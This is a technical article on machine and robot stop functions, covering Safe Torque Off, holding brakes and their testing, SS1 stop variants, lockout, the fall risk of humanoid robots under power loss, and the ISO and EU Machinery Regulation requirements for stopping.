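The brake also has to receive its command to close. SEW-Eurodrive's drives switch off their brake control when STO removes the 24 volts, but the company does not class that control as safety-related. A fault in it could leave the coil powered and the brake open while the motor has no torque. Schneider Electric tells users not to rely on the motor's internal holding brake as a safety measure, and its drive has no safety-rated output for an external brake. IEC 61800-5-2 defines Safe Brake Control (SBC) for this purpose. On a drive without SBC, the safety controller has to switch the brake.

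Brakes are also much more likely to fail than STO circuits. In one example, Werner and colleagues calculate a mean time to dangerous failure of 380 years for a holding brake that closes every ten minutes, day and night. That is about 300 dangerous failures per billion hours, compared with 0.8 for Control Techniques' STO circuit. The brake's quality therefore matters far more than the STO circuit's to someone standing under a raised arm.

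### Wear and brake tests

A holding brake wears little when it closes on a joint that is already at rest. Beckhoff rates its brakes for more than 10 million switching cycles but calls them unsuitable for stopping a moving motor, because nothing monitors their wear. Werner and colleagues cite German test rules for emergency brakes on linear axes that require 1,000,000 cycles under a static load but only 2,000 stops of a moving load.

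If STO cuts torque to a moving arm ten times a day and the brake has to catch the arm each time, a brake that can make 2,000 such stops lasts 200 days. Brake wear is one reason why DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), an information sheet on machine parts that can fall, recommends category 1 stops where the risk assessment allows them. In a category 1 stop, the motor slows the arm before torque is cut, so the brake only has to hold it. The sheet replaces the 2012 edition reprinted in Werner and colleagues' guide.

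Oil on the friction surfaces can also weaken a brake, and this may go unnoticed while the motor carries the load. DGUV therefore calls for an automatic test at least every eight hours or once per shift. The motor pushes against the closed brake until the brake is holding 1.3 times the load's torque. If the weight of an arm puts 40 newton-metres on the joint, the motor adds 12 newton-metres in the same direction, and the joint must not move.

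*Brake testing*, from the manual for ABB's CRB 15000 robot arm, describes a simpler test without that margin. Users move each joint to the position where the load is heaviest, switch the motors off and check whether the arm stays in place. A brake that can hold only 1.05 times the load would pass this test but fail DGUV's. The manual also recommends running the robot's built-in brake check as part of regular maintenance.

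The brake test can cause a fall if the brake is weak. SEW-Eurodrive's *Functional description of the static brake test* bars people from the danger zone during the test and requires hoists to withstand a fall, for example with buffers. In a cell with a locked door, the controller can run the test just before someone enters. SEW-Eurodrive's *Regular call-up of the brake test* allows access only if the brake passes.

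A brake that can hold 1.3 times the load at rest may still take too long to stop a moving load, because friction linings behave differently in motion. Werner and colleagues recommend a second test at least once a year. The control system cuts the motor's torque while the axis is moving at a set speed, applies the brake, and measures how far and how long the axis keeps moving. If either value is too high, the machine must not run again until the problem with the brake has been corrected.

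How much protection a person needs depends on where they are. The table gives examples of what DGUV considers suitable:

| Situation | Suitable protection |
|---|---|
| The arm is parked where nobody can get under it | One holding brake |
| Someone briefly reaches under the arm | One holding brake with automatic tests |
| Someone has to work under the arm in automatic operation | A holding brake plus a second brake or a mechanical counterweight |
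| Someone repairs the arm | A support, a mechanical lock or a brake certified as safe on its own |

During setup, DGUV accepts a single tested brake even if someone briefly has to stand under the arm, as long as further measures are in place, such as reduced speed and an enabling device. According to the drive maker STOBER, the machine tool standard DIN EN ISO 16090-1 builds on DGUV's sheet but requires regular brake tests in every case.

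### Cutting torque at once or braking first

A category 0 stop needs no program or sensor once the STO input is off, but the joint coasts or falls until friction or a brake stops it. A category 1 stop is usually much shorter, as the swinging arm shows, but its braking depends on a working drive, motor controller and speed measurement.

Werner and colleagues leave the choice between immediate STO and braking first in an emergency stop to each machine's risk assessment. The deciding factor is the time from the stop command to standstill. If a person can reach an arm in half a second and the arm coasts for 2 seconds, immediate STO does not protect them. If the arm is light and slow, or already at rest, braking first has no benefit and gives a fault more time to take effect.

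Whether the robot should brake first also depends on why it is stopping. When a light curtain detects a person, the drive is most likely working and can brake. When the drive's own monitoring finds a fault, the cause is often unknown, and the circuit that brakes the motor may have failed. Werner and colleagues write that in most such cases the only option is to activate STO and let the motor coast.

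On an AI-controlled robot, the designer also has to decide which program does the braking. A policy running at 50 Hz sends 25 more targets in half a second, and if these still reach the motors, the robot may continue its task until STO acts. The motion controller should therefore ignore the policy as soon as a stop is requested and follow a fixed braking ramp.

### A timer or a monitored ramp

In Safe Stop 1 (SS1), the drive's ordinary control software brakes the motor, and a separate safety-rated part of the system then activates STO whether or not the braking has worked. IEC 61800-5-2 defines three variants:

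- **SS1-t** starts the braking and activates STO after a fixed time.
- **SS1-r** monitors the braking and activates STO once the motor is slow enough. If the speed does not fall as it should, STO acts early.
- **SS1-d** controls the deceleration itself within set limits. Werner and colleagues knew of no product that used it.

SS1-t is the easiest to build. On a drive whose only safety input is STO, a safety relay with two outputs is enough. One output triggers braking, and the other switches off the STO input half a second later.

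Its weakness is that nothing checks the braking during that half second. Werner and colleagues warn that a faulty drive may fail to brake, or in the worst case even accelerate, until STO acts. Suppose a wheeled robot is moving at 1 metre per second when someone requests a stop, and a fault makes it accelerate at 5 metres per second² for the full 0.5 seconds:

distance = 1 × 0.5 + ½ × 5 × 0.5² ≈ 1.1 metres

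speed = 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 metres per second

When STO acts, the robot has about 12 times the kinetic energy it had at the stop request, and it still has to coast to a halt.

SS1-r would cut the torque much sooner. Suppose the normal ramp slows the robot by 2 metres per second², and the monitor activates STO when the robot's speed is 0.2 metres per second above the ramp. If the robot accelerates at 5 metres per second², the gap between its speed and the ramp grows at 7 metres per second² and reaches the limit after about 29 milliseconds. If the robot keeps a constant speed, the gap reaches the limit after 100 milliseconds.

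The next table gives the total stopping distance, assuming that the robot loses 1 metre per second every second while coasting and that STO acts without delay:

| What the drive does after the stop request | SS1-t with 0.5 seconds | SS1-r |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes normally | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Keeps its speed | 1.0 m | 0.6 m |
| Accelerates | 7.3 m | 0.7 m |

In this example, immediate STO would stop the robot in 0.5 metres in every case. SS1-r halves that distance when the drive works and adds at most 20 centimetres when it does not. SS1-t also halves the distance when the drive works, but the robot can travel dangerously far when it does not.

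Werner and colleagues consider SS1-r essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs several tonnes and could break loose if out of balance. The operator has to stop an unbalanced drum quickly, and a drive that accelerated it instead would make an accident far more likely. Similar reasoning supports SS1-r on a fast or heavy robot. SS1-t can be enough if the robot is too weak to gain much speed before the timer runs out.

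The length of the timer is a compromise. The robot in the example needs one second to brake to a stop from 2 metres per second. A 0.5-second timer would cut the torque while the robot was still moving at 1 metre per second, and it would coast for another half metre. A 1-second timer would avoid this but give a faulty drive twice as long to accelerate.

SS1-r needs a reliable speed measurement. Many drives use an encoder, a sensor on the motor shaft that produces a sine and a cosine signal as the shaft turns. The drive can check that the squares of the two signals add up to 1, which reveals many electrical faults. But if the encoder comes loose from the shaft, it can stand still while the motor turns, and its signals still pass this check. The monitor would then read zero speed and activate STO too early, so the robot would coast instead of braking. Some manufacturers make the mechanical connection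 strong enough that designers may rule out this fault.

### When the drive cannot brake

SS1 guarantees that the torque will end, but not that the robot will brake. Every drive that Werner and colleagues knew of had a single power section, so one fault there can remove the braking torque. Control Techniques write that braking by the drive is not a high-integrity function, and they require an independent fail-safe brake wherever people's safety depends on braking.

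A loss of power can have the same effect. Drives that power their control electronics from the DC bus can keep braking for a while after the supply fails, because the slowing motor returns energy to the bus. In drives whose electronics run on the mains, or on a separate 24-volt supply that usually fails with the mains, the motor coasts and any load it was holding falls. On a battery-powered robot, the designer has to check what happens to the braking if someone opens the battery switch during an SS1 stop.

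In one example from Werner and colleagues, a roll mill has two independent ways to stop. The first is an ordinary drive without safety functions, which brakes the rollers electrically. The second is a spring-operated brake with more torque than the motor at every speed, so it can stop the rollers even if the motor is still driving them. Two encoders measure how far the rollers turn during a stop, and the control system tests the drive and the brake every eight hours.

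The complete chain, including its switches and safety controller, has about 140 dangerous failures per billion hours and reaches PL d, even though the drive's mean time to dangerous failure is only 20 years. The same approach could suit a robot arm on a fixed base, although a brake stronger than the motor adds weight to each joint.

### Why STO does not replace lockout

Lockout means disconnecting a machine from its energy sources and locking the switch open, so that nobody can reconnect it while someone is working inside. STO does neither, and it lasts only as long as its input stays off, so a colleague who resets the safety controller from outside the cell can restore torque.

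Under IEC 60204-1, a device that only prevents an unexpected start can be enough for inspections and adjustments. It can also be enough for minor electrical work, such as replacing a plug-in part, if there is no risk of shock or burns and the device stays effective throughout. Repairs and more extensive work require an isolating switch. Werner and colleagues stress that a high Performance Level does not change this, because the rating describes how reliably STO prevents torque and does not cover voltage.

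Voltage can remain in the drive after someone has opened the isolating switch. SEW-Eurodrive tells users to wait at least ten minutes for the drive's capacitors to discharge. A 1-millifarad capacitor discharging through a 100,000-ohm resistor takes almost four minutes to fall from 560 volts to 60 volts. If the resistor is broken, it takes far longer, so a mechanic should measure the voltage instead of relying on the waiting time.

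For a robot arm, a lockout could go as follows:

1. Lower the arm onto a support or lock it in place mechanically.
2. Open the mains switch or remove the battery. Each person working on the robot puts their own lock on the switch.
3. Release the air or hydraulic pressure, and secure any springs and counterweights.
4. Wait for the capacitors to discharge, then measure the voltage.
5. Try to start the robot, to check that the right switch is open.

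The EU's Machinery Directive requires machines to have isolators for all their energy sources and a safe way to release any energy that remains. For a machine with a plug, unplugging it is enough if the person working on it can always see that the plug is still out. Seeing a robot's removable battery on the floor next to it gives similar reassurance.

The mechanical steps matter because a repair can remove the part that holds the arm. According to DGUV, the brake inside the drive motor is usually all that holds a vertical axis at standstill, and removing the motor removes that brake too.

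An accident at Tesla's Fremont factory in July 2023 may have happened this way. A robotics technician is suing Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc in California for $51 million, Manufacturing Dive reports. He was helping an engineer take apart a Fanuc robot when its arm struck him and, he says, knocked him unconscious. According to the complaint, quoted by The Independent, the engineer was trying to remove the motor at the robot's base when the arm released "suddenly and without warning". It attributes the force to the arm's own power and to a counterbalance of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes).

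These are the technician's allegations, not a court's findings. If they are correct, locking the isolating switch open could have cut the arm's own power, but only a support or mechanical lock could have held back the counterbalance.

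## What if the robot needs power to stay upright?

A robot standing on two legs falls after STO because only its motors keep it upright, whereas a brake or a support can hold up an arm on a fixed base.

An object such as a table stays balanced without power while its centre of mass is above the area its feet enclose. A humanoid robot has a high centre of mass above a small area, so it soon starts to lean, and its leg motors have to push it back many times a second. Without torque from those motors, the knees fold and nothing corrects the lean.

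Brakes on every joint keep the knees from folding, but a robot that locks up in the middle of a step still topples. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from an IEEE study group, concludes that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

For a 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, the energy available for a fall is:

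energy = mass × gravity × height = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

A falling robot can release as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 6.3 metres. When it walks into someone at 1 metre per second, it has only 35 joules of kinetic energy, so cutting torque to prevent that collision could cause a far worse one.

The robot also falls quickly. If it stays stiff, a lean of 3 degrees grows to 30 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. Prather and Keller report that current humanoids average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. The head of a stiff robot that tall would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. Prather and Keller warn that the robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

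Going limp seems to be about the worst way for a robot to fall. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated falls of the Unitree G1 after pushes and after the failure of one leg motor. Of the four responses they compared, going limp (zero torque) caused the highest contact forces, the most kinetic energy in the moving body parts and the hardest impacts at the joints' end stops. Holding the standing pose was only slightly better on contact force and kinetic energy.

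### A humanoid that stops by standing still

Machine safety standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless, but a walking robot can fall when its power is cut. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". In their cell at Siemens, the safe state is therefore for the robot to stand still and keep its balance under power.

In a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, a G1 carries small cubes between two stations along a conveyor, which blocks most of the perimeter. The parts up to the safety controller are ordinary certified products, but no relay or contactor can cut the robot's power. The wireless stop message only makes the walking policy bring the robot to a standstill.

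Ding and colleagues list how long each step takes:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Settings |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Message crosses the wireless network | 30–39 ms normally, 192 ms at most | Measured, with a limit from the settings |
| Program on the robot receives it | 5–20 ms | Measured |
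| Robot reaches a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured on video |

The reported worst case is about 1.1 seconds, assuming the longest normal wireless delay. If the message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the receiver allows, the total is about 1.27 seconds. Either way, the robot's movement accounts for most of the time.

The response time determines how far away the light curtain has to be. ISO 13855 assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, which gives 1.76 metres for a response of 1.1 seconds and about 2 metres for 1.27 seconds. The allowance for a hand reaching through the curtain is added to this distance, which is already more than the cell's shorter side.

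The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At an illustrative speed of 0.5 metres per second, it would cover another 55 centimetres in 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues limit this distance by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks to. Their formula for the robot's advance adds a braking distance even though the response time already includes the stop, so the result is conservative.

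A more abrupt stop would not necessarily help, because it can tip the robot over. A robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so Ding and colleagues base the distance on the slowest case, in which the stop request comes mid-step.

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the connection fails by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but after 12 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 22%. They leave the reliability tests and a full set of stopping distances to a later study.

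They claim no safety rating for the robot's part of the chain, partly because its computer is unrated. The robot also relies on a proprietary balancing policy where the Siemens example uses monitored contactors with a known failure rate to cut the power. Nobody has established how often that policy fails, which of its faults automatic tests would detect, or what the robot does when one occurs.

A safety-rated computer would solve only part of this. Prather and Keller point out that failures per hour is a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall when nothing in it is broken. For example, a controller that works perfectly on a dry floor may fail on a wet one. Prather and Keller recommend also measuring how often a behaviour succeeds under given conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do.

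### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A stop request can arrive when the robot can't stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues train a neural network to recognise such moments. Three of these researchers also worked on Ding and colleagues' study.

One approach starts with a fixed stopping controller that brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the ground. A state of the robot counts as safely stoppable if this controller, taking over at that instant, would probably bring the robot to that pose within a time limit, without the robot falling, colliding with anything or exceeding a joint's limits. The designer chooses how high the probability has to be. A better stopping controller would make more states stoppable, so the answers of a network trained to identify these states apply only to the controller it was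 trained on.

The training works as follows:

1. Record the robot's states while it does its task, in this case taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down.
2. Recreate many of these states in a simulator, run the stopping controller from each one, and note whether the stop succeeds.
3. Train the network to predict the result from the state.
4. Find where the network makes its largest errors, simulate more stops from there, and train it again.

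The last step saves work because most states are easy to classify. The table compares it with sampling states evenly, using simulated data:

| Sampling | Simulated stops for training | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 30 runs of the task | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Targeted, 54 runs | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even, 54 runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

Targeted sampling used about 40% fewer simulated stops than the largest data set and performed nearly as well. But the network still classified about one in eight unsafe states as safe.

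On five new runs of a real G1, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues labelled the robot's recorded states as safe or unsafe by replaying them in the simulator, so these figures do not measure how often a physical stop would have succeeded. When they raised the simulated floor's friction, the share of unsafe states that the network recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. They explain that on a floor with more grip, an abrupt stop can tip the robot over the edges of its feet.

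The results also provide limited evidence about falls. In the simulated tests, a state was typically unsafe because the robot's upper body would hit something during the stop while its legs stood still.

With a more cautious threshold, the network recognised 99.38% of unsafe states in simulation but also flagged 38% of safe states as unsafe. A robot that stopped at each warning would get little work done. Sun and colleagues argue that a figure above 99% satisfies SIL 2. They are probably referring to the scale for safety functions that rarely have to act, where SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands. Machinery standards use dangerous failures per hour instead.

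If the robot enters an unsafe state once an hour and the network misses 0.62% of these states, it misses 6.2 million per billion hours. Even if only one miss in 1,000 coincided with a stop request, there would be 6,200 dangerous failures per billion hours, about six times the SIL 2 limit.

A safety rating also covers broken hardware and mistakes in development, which accuracy in a simulator doesn't measure. Ding and colleagues, writing later, are more cautious. They expect such a monitor to reduce the remaining risk but write that it doesn't by itself provide the evidence for a rating.

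### Sitting or kneeling before the power goes off

Standing still before STO acts only delays the fall. To avoid falling, the robot has to reach a pose that needs no torque. Kneeling might lower the 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass to 0.5 metres, which leaves about 340 joules of potential energy, and sitting on the floor might lower it to 0.25 metres, which leaves about 170. Ding and colleagues' robot neither kneels nor sits, so it needs a working battery and balance controller for as long as the stop lasts.

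The safety controller can enforce the power cut with a timer, as in SS1. Suppose the robot needs 3 seconds to stop and sit down, and STO acts after 4. If the balance controller works, the robot is already sitting when it goes limp. If the balance controller doesn't respond to the request and the robot keeps walking at 1 metre per second, it covers 4 metres and then falls. A shorter timer reduces that distance but may cut the torque before a working robot has finished sitting down.

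Boston Dynamics' Spot can already sit before it loses power, but it has four legs and stands much lower. A humanoid also needs free floor space, so it can't kneel safely on a staircase or with a child standing at its feet. Prather and Keller note that the movements a robot makes to reach a stable state can create hazards.

### Shorted windings

A drive can also soften a collapse by connecting each motor's wires together, which brakes the joints as the robot's weight turns them. Synapticon makes drives for humanoids, and its *White Paper* proposes using this method instead of STO on two-legged robots, calling the result a "Safe Guided Fall".

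At low speed, the strength of the braking follows from the motor and the gearbox:

joint damping = gear ratio² × motor constant² / winding resistance

With a 10:1 gearbox, a motor constant of 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the damping is 10 newton-metres for every radian per second. A knee carrying 40 newton-metres would speed up to 4 radians per second, and at that speed it would fold through 90 degrees in about 0.4 seconds. A 20:1 gearbox would give four times the damping and stretch this to about 1.6 seconds, so the choice of gearbox can determine whether the robot drops or descends gradually.

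Shorted windings can't hold the robot up, because a motor at rest generates no current. This supports Synapticon's other descriptions of a collapse and contradicts its *POSITRON Whitepaper*, a trade-show summary, which states that the damping "keeps the robot upright".

Damped joints also do little to stop a robot from tipping over. A robot that topples over the edge of its foot turns about a point on the floor, where there is no motor to brake it. If its joints are very stiff, it falls as one rigid piece.

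Synapticon's award submission, *ACTILINK-JD featuring POSITRON Safety AI*, describes the collapse as "directional", away from people nearby, and shows patterns of stiff and loose joints. It also claims certification to PL e. Such a certificate could show that the drives reliably short the windings, but not that a robot pushed towards a person will fall the other way. The submission contains no measurements of impact force or falling direction.

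Tests of software damping give a rough idea of what to expect. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 5,000 falls of a G1. Damping lowered the average peak contact force from 4,036 newtons with the ordinary walking policy to 3,138, but holding a standing pose lowered it about as much, to 3,132. Damping also reduced peak joint torque, so it may protect the robot more than a person under it.

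Damping can also follow STO instead of replacing it. Roboteq's *short circuit current calculation during 3 phase short of a bldc motor* describes a separate switch for mobile robots that shorts the motor's wires a few milliseconds after the STO signal arrives. The delay ensures the drive's power stage is off first. A mechanical brake then brings the motor to a complete stop.

### Learning to fall

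Meng and colleagues train a policy that helps a robot fall with less damage. A small network monitors the robot's joint and balance sensors, and when it predicts an unavoidable fall, the falling policy takes over from the walking policy. In simulation, the warning came 0.41 seconds before impact. The robot usually pulled in its legs to lower its pelvis and often used its arms to absorb the impact.

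This lowered the average peak contact force to 1,279 newtons, well below the figure for damping. The robot's head or hands hit something in 0.7% of cases, compared with 56% with damping. The improvement was smaller on a real G1, where the peak impulse, the force added up over 100 milliseconds, fell by 22% compared with damping, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs often do the worst damage.

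A false alarm would make a healthy robot fall. The warning network misjudged 0.06% of stable states. At 50 judgements a second, that would mean 108 false alarms an hour if the errors were spread evenly over ordinary walking. The real number should be much lower, because the test data came from deliberately disturbed walking and errors tend to cluster. Meng and colleagues' push tests on the real robot produced no false alarms.

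Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, train a single policy to keep a humanoid robot balanced, soften the fall if that fails, and then stand the robot back up, without switching to a separate falling mode. During part of the training, they disable the motors for up to a second before the policy regains control. This could help a robot recover from a brief loss of torque, but not from STO, which keeps the motors from producing torque.

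All these policies are designed to protect the robot, and they protect bystanders only by accident. In training, Meng and colleagues penalise impacts on the robot's head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts on its torso. Landing on the sturdy torso limits damage to the robot but could badly hurt someone underneath. The training doesn't reward the robot for missing a person, and the robot couldn't locate one anyway because its sensors measure only its own body.

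Padding needs no sensors or power to protect a robot when it falls. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with pads that are soft in normal use and stiffen on impact. The robot suffered severe damage after one or two dynamic falls without the pads, but withstood more than thirty falls with them, including some caused by cutting its power.

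In separate tests, Wang and colleagues pushed the robot over and measured the pressure under its torso. The pads reduced the peak from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. These figures come from a hard floor and don't translate directly into injuries. The pads would spread the force of a blow, but a person under the robot would still bear its weight.

### A wider base or an empty floor

A humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base can lose torque without falling, so STO works almost as it does on an industrial arm. The wheels need brakes on a slope, and the arms may still drop.

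Such a base can tip over if it brakes too hard:

largest safe deceleration = gravity × distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels / height of the centre of mass

With a distance of 0.25 metres and a height of 0.6 metres, the limit is about 4.1 metres per second². If the robot holds a heavy box out in front and the distance shrinks to 0.1 metres, the limit drops to about 1.6. A designer can calculate this in advance, which is much easier than proving that a walking policy will keep its balance. The drawback is that the robot can't climb stairs. A robot that balances on two wheels doesn't avoid the problem, because it also needs its motors to stay upright.

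If the robot has to walk, the designer can keep people out of its fall zone, the area it could hit when it topples. Synapticon adds a term for this zone, based on the robot's height and speed, to the usual formula for the distance between people and robots.

An average humanoid that falls with one arm raised could reach about 2.1 metres from its feet. If it is walking at 1 metre per second and takes a second to fall, it travels another metre. A person walking towards it covers almost 1.8 metres during a response time of 1.1 seconds. These distances add up to nearly 5 metres, in every direction the robot might walk.

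The G1 in Ding and colleagues' cell is about 1.3 metres tall, according to Xu and colleagues. The cell is 1.5 metres wide, so a robot standing in the middle could fall across the edge. The light curtain, which detects people entering, would not stop the fall. Ding and colleagues accept that faults in the balancing policy call for physical protection, which could be a fence or a rope from an overhead rail. Either would largely defeat the purpose of building a humanoid, which is to let it work where people work.

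### Back to relying on software

STO is valuable because no program between the policy and the motor can prevent it. A balanced stop puts several of those programs back into the safety function:

| Response to a stop request | What must work on the robot | If the robot's main computer freezes |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Balance controller, sensors, drives, battery | The robot falls or keeps moving |
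| Sit down, then STO | The same until the robot is down, plus STO | The robot may keep moving or fall, but STO ends the torque |
| Short the windings | Drives or a separate switch | The robot collapses with damped joints |
| Protective fall | Fall policy, sensors, drives, battery | The robot falls without protection |
| Immediate STO on two legs | STO circuit | The robot falls limp |
| Immediate STO on a wide wheeled base | STO circuit, wheel brakes | The robot stays upright |

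Which program fails determines how serious this dependence is. If a language model chooses a dangerous task, a separate balance controller can still stop the robot. In Ding and colleagues' cell, though, the walking policy also carries out the stop. If that policy is causing the dangerous movement, the stop message works only if the faulty program carries it out correctly.

A designer could give the stop function its own balance controller, running on a safety-rated computer with its own sensors. A controller that only keeps the robot standing still is easier to test than one that also makes it walk and carry things. But it would have to take over in the middle of a movement started by the main control program, when the robot may already be unable to stop without falling.

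Keeping STO as a backup also adds a risk of falls. A broken STO wire counts as a safe failure on an ordinary machine, so PFH doesn't include it, but it can make a walking robot fall. Suppose each drive's STO circuit has 40 such failures per billion hours, and the robot has 12 leg joints. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 4,000 hours a year would then have about 19 falls a year from this cause alone.

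### When a fall is the lesser harm

Sun and colleagues write that a humanoid "cannot simply cut power" in an emergency stop, and Ding and colleagues design their stop accordingly. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a description of a client project, also rejects relying on STO alone but accepts that some falls are unavoidable. For some robots already on sale, such as AgiBot's X2, a fall is an acceptable last resort.

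These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the better choice depends on how likely the balanced stop is to work. Suppose one fall in five injures someone nearby, and a robot that fails to stop injures someone half the time. If the balanced stop fails once in 1,000 requests, it would cause one injury per 2,000 requests, while immediate STO would cause 400. Immediate STO would be better only if the balanced stop failed more than 40% of the time.

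Once the balanced stop has visibly failed, cutting torque becomes safer than letting the robot continue. Cutting torque injures the person in a fifth of cases, compared with half if the robot continues. With these numbers, the robot should first try to stop under power, and STO should act if that fails.

That order works only if something independent of the balance controller can detect that the stop has failed. One option is safety-rated speed monitoring in the drives, but a robot has to move its legs quickly to regain its balance. A strict speed limit would cut the torque during a recovery step and make the robot fall, while a looser limit would let a dangerous movement continue for longer. A person with an emergency stop button can judge the situation better but needs a second or more to react.

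The risks also depend on the robot's surroundings. In a fenced cell with nobody inside, immediate STO risks little more than damage to the robot, so there is hardly any reason to rely on the balance controller. Beside a frail patient's bed, either a fall or a failed stop could be fatal. A robot on a wide wheeled base is safer there until someone can show how often the balanced stop fails.

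## What do standards and laws require of a robot's stop functions?

A robot maker must obey the law but can usually choose whether to follow a standard, a set of technical rules that experts agree on through a body such as ISO. In the EU, once the European Commission lists a standard in the Official Journal, a machine built to that standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex to *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the main standard for industrial robots, describes the standard as "one voluntary means" of meeting those requirements. A manufacturer that chooses another design has to show that the design meets them.

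The EU's rules on stopping don't mention STO, and ISO 10218-2 defines an emergency stop by its result, the end of all hazardous machine functions. STO is therefore one accepted way to stop a robot, and a monitored contactor can be another.

Which safety standard fits a robot depends on where it works and whether it needs power to stay upright:

| Robot | Safety standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot, such as an arm in a factory | ISO 10218-1 (the robot) and ISO 10218-2 (the complete application) | New editions published in February 2025 |
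| Service or home robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision drafted in 2024 |
| Industrial robot that balances | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |

### What ISO 10218 asks of an industrial robot

The 2011 editions of ISO 10218 generally required PL d and a Category 3 structure for every safety-related control function. The 2025 editions mostly set a level for each function instead. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives these examples from Part 2:

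| Safety function | Must the robot application have it? | Default rating |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Yes | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Yes | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function, such as a handheld switch | Under certain conditions | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 millimetres per second | Yes | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest rating in the table, which fits its role as a backup to automatic safeguards. The speed limit gives people time to press the button. In the 1.5 seconds this might take, an arm at 250 millimetres per second moves only about 38 centimetres.

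These ratings are much easier to reach than the SIL 3 that drive makers advertise. The chain with thirty weaker drives missed SIL 3, but its failure rate would be well within the limit for PL d. So for most industrial robots, a designer gains little from an STO circuit with an even lower failure rate.

A software stop usually still doesn't meet the requirements. Werner and colleagues rate a stop through the drive's microprocessor alone at PL b at most, which is below the default even for an emergency stop. Very weak robots may be an exception, because the new Part 1 puts robots that pose no significant hazard in Class 1, where PL b is usually enough.

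Designers can depart from the default ratings if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these ratings informative (guidance only), while the component maker IDEC lists it as normative (binding). The difference matters less than it seems, because the standard lets designers either use the defaults or justify other ratings.

ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, so the motors must eventually lose power. For protective stops, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required at least one of category 0 or 1 but permitted an additional one of category 2 if the robot monitored its standstill. The contents list in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) includes monitored standstill as a separate safety function.

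The new editions also require a normal stop for uses such as ending a shift. It has to work safely, without dropping a load. IBF Solutions explains that this should discourage people from using the emergency stop routinely. On an arm whose emergency stop activates STO during motion, fewer emergency stops would also reduce brake wear.

### What EU law says about stopping

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, separates three kinds of stop:

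- A **normal stop** brings the machine safely to a complete stop, after which the energy supply to its actuators must be cut off.
- An **operational stop** leaves the energy on, but the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.
- An **emergency stop** must end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks".

The Regulation's wording on emergency stops suits a walking robot better than a demand to cut its power would, because a walking robot that loses power can fall, and a fall is an additional risk. The Regulation also allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include sitting down. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop device if the device would not reduce the risk.

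Other clauses are harder for a walking robot to meet. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part may fall. A humanoid whose battery fails in mid-step could break both rules. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. For a humanoid, that could mean a second battery or a fence around its fall zone.

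The emergency stop must work in every operating mode. The Unitree G1's Damp() command would not be enough by itself, because debug mode disables it. The stop must also latch, and releasing it must not restart the machine. If other equipment, such as a conveyor feeding the robot parts, could be dangerous when the robot stops, the stop controls must be able to stop that equipment too.

The Regulation also requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. An AI policy that overwrites a zero-speed command 20 milliseconds later would violate this requirement. The Regulation doesn't specify how to prevent this, so a designer could latch the stop in a safety-rated controller or remove torque with STO.

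### Protecting the stop from tampering and learning

The Regulation requires manufacturers to identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must record evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate change to its software or configuration. It must also be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. A log must track the version of safety software for five years after each upload.

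These rules would help an investigator find out who changed a safety controller's program, but not necessarily that the changed program no longer works, as the Rockwell Automation case showed. A wired STO circuit without software has less to protect and log.

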